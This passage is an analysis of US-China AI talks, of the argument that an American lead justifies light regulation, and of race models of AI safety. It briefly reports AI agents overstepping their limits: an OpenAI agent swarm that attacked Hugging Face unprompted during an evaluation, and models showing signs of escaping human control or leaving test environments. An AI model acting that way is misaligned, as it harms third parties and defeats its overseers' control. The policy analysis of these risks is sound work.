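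The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with similar questions in stages. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified the cables, the equipment and who would run each end. It reserved the line for emergencies but did not define an emergency. In 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the explosion of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold was easier to write than one for AI, because a nuclear explosion is rare and unmistakable, while AI agents misbehave often, usually without causing harm.

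Even a well-specified crisis line works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to treat contact in a crisis as a favour they can withhold, whereas American officials regard it as a safety measure. It is unclear from the September texts which approach will apply to the AI channel.

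### A useful start or little substance?

Analysts who welcome the agreements mostly value the habits they might create. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability outlast the two leaders' personal goodwill. Three weeks before the Washington summit, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. She found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

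According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the governments start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow them down. This seems the most realistic first step. For example, two teams could agree on what to call an agent that leaves its test environment, or compare how they record such events, without describing any particular model.

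Some analysts doubt that much more will follow. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said they value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but that modest steps were possible.

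Bessent denied that competition was an obstacle, saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, however, he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government can want to win and still want to hear about the other side's accidents. Cai Cuihong objects that these two aims interfere with each other, because the harder each country seeks safety through a technological advantage, the less safe both may become, unless they agree on some limits.

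Recent history supports both camps. The 2024 Geneva meeting seemed to have achieved little when it ended, but the nuclear understanding followed about six months later, although the leaders might have reached it anyway. The effort then lapsed when the US president changed. The sceptics are right about the substance of what the governments have published so far, which is a promise to talk and a promise to build a telephone line. The supporters are making a prediction, which the governments could confirm with easy, visible steps such as naming the offices at each end of the line, sending a test message and publishing one example of an incident that would qualify. None of these would require either country to slow down or reveal a secret, so failure to do them by the spring would suggest that the channel was mainly for show.

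### What was due in Miami

Trump is to host Xi and other G20 leaders in mid-December at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. Trade is the two countries' main unfinished business. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which they extended by two months in September. Analysts thought the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

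Reuters' preview of the Miami meeting, as carried by AsiaOne, listed no AI item. The subject could come up again through the "action plan" for relations that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, since Xi listed AI safety among the areas for closer coordination. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

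## Whether the lead is a reason to avoid stricter rules

Trump told the August meeting that he wanted rules that would let American AI companies "continue to lead". He made the same argument more bluntly in Ireland on 13 September 2026, when he answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang reported that he accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rule. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". When a reporter asked whether he was minimising the risks, he answered that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot".

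Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The United States is ahead of China in AI.
2. Whoever wins AI wins.
3. Strict rules would slow American companies down.
4. China would not slow down.
5. So American rules must be light.

Trump's argument against stricter rules assumes that China would carry on regardless, though he did not say so in Ireland. If China slowed down by the same amount, strict American rules would not change the lead. The US does lead, by two to seven months on the tests, so the dispute is over the other steps in the argument.

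### What winning would mean

Bessent has gone further than Trump, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. Amodei disagrees with Trump about speed but agrees with Bessent about the danger of China winning. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Chinese developers would take risks that American companies avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

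The best argument for "whoever wins AI wins" is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If AI did most of the research and ability doubled every month instead of every four months, a country with a six-month lead would have AI 64 times (2^6) as capable as its rival's, instead of about 2.8 times. A country that far ahead might be able to disable its rival's AI projects before the rival caught up, which could make a short lead at the right moment permanent.

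Bauschard replies that a better model does not turn into military power by itself. A country also needs minerals, drones, trained crews and a way to move them to the war, and China is strong in manufacturing. An advantage also has to be big enough to beat the other side's defences and last beyond the next model release. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether a technological lead would give the winner a decisive advantage, and warns that officials who expect such an advantage might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

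This premise is also in tension with Trump's optimism. An AI system powerful enough to settle a contest between two nuclear powers could do enormous damage if its makers lost control of it. Trump's argument works only if AI is that powerful and the warnings are about "things that won't happen". Bauschard makes a similar complaint about Amodei, who worries that AI will escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that governments will control it.

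### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

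He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors, so he wanted government support.
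- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei did not propose halting training. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking tools from China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI replied to Dario Amodei the same day, and headlines grouped the three men together, but only Amodei had a plan. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Altman's reply as "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Neither reply contains a speed limit, a date or a commitment.

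In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. Karpf also did not want the industry to police itself. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump.

### What the rules would cost

Strict rules vary widely in how they affect the speed of AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. To limit self-improvement, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones.

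The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long such measures would delay AI progress. The figures below are medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period, from January 2027 | 2 months to the full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
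| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic will try as an experiment | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These figures come from a model of AI progress with wide error ranges, but they give a sense of scale. If China's progress were unaffected, the longer waiting period would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead by the time AI research was automated, and all of it by the later milestone. Trump's premise is correct for a rule like that. It is much weaker for audits and outside evaluators, which take staff time but need not delay research by months. According to Amodei, the White House's own Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

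A defender of Trump's position could reply that rules accumulate. Amodei wants an agency with the discretion to make the waiting period much longer, and a company with a three-month lead could lose it if its regulator made more than a few mistakes.

On the other hand, slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from following American models, but if it were half, a rule that delayed American companies by four months would delay Chinese ones by about two, and the lead would shrink by about two months instead of four.

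### Whether China would slow down

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

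Such texts are limited evidence of what China will do. *Qiushi* tells officials which ideas the leadership finds acceptable, so the essay makes it safer for a Chinese regulator to propose strict tests, but it does not require anyone to carry them out. The essay also suits Chinese diplomacy, which presents China as a responsible power that wants global rules.

China has not always followed through on legislation it announces. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan. China does enforce narrower rules, though. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, which was stricter than any US federal rule at the time. The assessments mostly cover political content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would delay a model because it might escape control.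 But they do show that Chinese companies can work under licensing rules and stay within months of the frontier.

Other evidence favours Trump. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that opponents of a moratorium have used this example. China's commerce ministry also reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay, but he had also called for tighter chip controls in it, so Beijing would probably have objected whatever it thought about slowing down.

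China is therefore unlikely to slow down alone, especially while it is behind, but the texts from November make it somewhat more plausible that it would slow down together with the United States. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over his concerns about AI, hopes Chinese developers will reach the same conclusion as he has and agree to "mutual slowing". The AI dialogue agreed in September contains no such offer from either side. A binding Chinese standard that delayed the release of a strong model, or limited the release of its weights, would be far better evidence than another essay that China is willing to slow down.

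### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead. According to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead. In his view, American companies can use some of the time their lead gives them to make their models safe. If he is right, leading "by a lot" is an argument for stricter rules.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to use the time a lead provides before models get much stronger. When developers race, researchers have less time to study models at each level of ability before more dangerous ones arrive. Racing also makes developers less willing to hold back when a test goes badly.

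Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, but an American lead of a few months is too short to provide even one extra year. His company, Anthropic, therefore wants to lengthen the lead. It has argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation would give democracies a commanding position by 2028.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too little. He expects safety to need many years of slower development, longer than any plausible lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

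Trump's alternative is to win the race first, which he suggested in Ireland would help to deal with the risks. He is partly right, because the country with the best models has more say over international standards and can use those models for defence. But winning helps only if the dangerous period comes after the race rather than during it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short theoretical paper from Oxford, describes when a leader can take precautions and still win. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability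 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the next by Δ. To overtake, the rival must cut its safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so its chance of success would be at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

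*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the rival, so its safety is Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In the model, the leader takes more care as its lead grows and less as enmity (*e*) rises. "Whoever wins AI wins" amounts to setting *e* at 1, its maximum, where a given lead improves safety the least.

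These percentages are not forecasts, but Δ can be related to a lead in months. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so Δ is the lead divided by the time a rival could gain by dropping all of its precautions. A three-month American lead is 0.5 if dropping them would save China six months, but only 0.1 if it would save 30 months.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include a government in their model, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and a law holds the leader to complete safety. The rival will then choose a safety level just under 0.9 and win. If *e* = 0.5, the law reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to about 10%. The leading country loses the race but values the result at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 it could expect from racing. If *e* = 1, the rival's victory is worth nothing to the leading country, which could expect 0.1 from racing and so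 is better off without the law. Whether the US would benefit from such a law therefore depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

Having more teams can also raise the risk. If *e* = 1, μ = 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are often closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese rivals, but Trump's argument treats the United States as a single competitor. A rule that bound all three companies would ease the pressure they put on each other, even if China ignored it.

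### Models that reach other results

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing the teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, even its own, and a 42% chance if both teams know both. On that view, publishing tests of the gap between the countries could do harm.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to the opposite view. In its model, two companies can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's models get ahead of safety research. A company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. The results differ partly because the teams in the Oxford model choose their level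 of safety only once, while these companies can watch each other and react.

In this model two companies acting purely for profit may slow down without any government. Suppose safety advances half as fast as a company can, and profits grow by 20% a year when both race. Two companies that are level then earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if the effective risk of disaster is above

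(1 − 0.5) × 20% = 10% a year.

When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels, racing forever is no longer stable. Under restraint, a company that is ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until safety or the other company catches up. The follower races throughout. The leader therefore uses its lead to wait, as Amodei recommends. According to the paper, the results might also apply to the United States and China.

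Roussel and colleagues model two countries that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause. When the countries are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. With a large gap, the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If both countries consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause.

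A simplified version shows why China's behaviour matters so much. Suppose a country is sure to lose if it pauses and sure to win if it races, unless racing causes a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of happening. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If the rival will be careful, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better once *C* is above about 5.7. If the rival will race with the same 15% risk, pausing gives up the win without reducing the danger, so the leader should race however bad a catastrophe would be. This is the most favourable case for Trump, but it depends on the assumption that a pause would lose the whole lead.

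Developers who fall behind may also become reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players did so in a race game. In a simplified version where each player is either always safe or always unsafe, the only stable outcome is for all players to be unsafe if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and for all to be safe if it is above about 92%. Between those figures, either outcome can be stable. A policy that pushed China further behind could therefore make Chinese developers less careful, even while giving American developers more time.

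### How long the lead lasts

Trump's argument is strongest if the decisive moment is a few months away, the winner gets almost everything and China will not stop. The United States could then lose the contest by waiting 90 days. But models would also be at their most dangerous in those months, and American companies would have no time to correct a mistake.

If the decisive moment is several years away, or never comes, a three-month delay now matters much less. The lead could switch between the countries more than once before then, and chip supply would matter more than the date of one release. If winning means selling more software and having a more productive economy, coming second is expensive but survivable, and lawmakers can weigh an AI rule as they would a rule on medicines or aircraft.

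It also matters whether the lead is growing or shrinking. If the American advantage in chips starts to widen the gap in 2027, companies will have more time for safety work later, and a strict rule will threaten the lead less then than it does today. If Chinese developers are about to catch up, American companies will soon lose their extra time whether or not they use it. That could justify using the lead now, either for safety work or to bargain with Beijing while China still has something to gain from a deal. A very large lead carries its own danger. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects before the advantage became permanent.

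A law could tie the waiting period to the measured lag, so that companies would wait longer when the lag was longer. Regulators would need better measurements than they have, because published estimates of the lag differ by several months, which is longer than the waiting period Amodei proposes.
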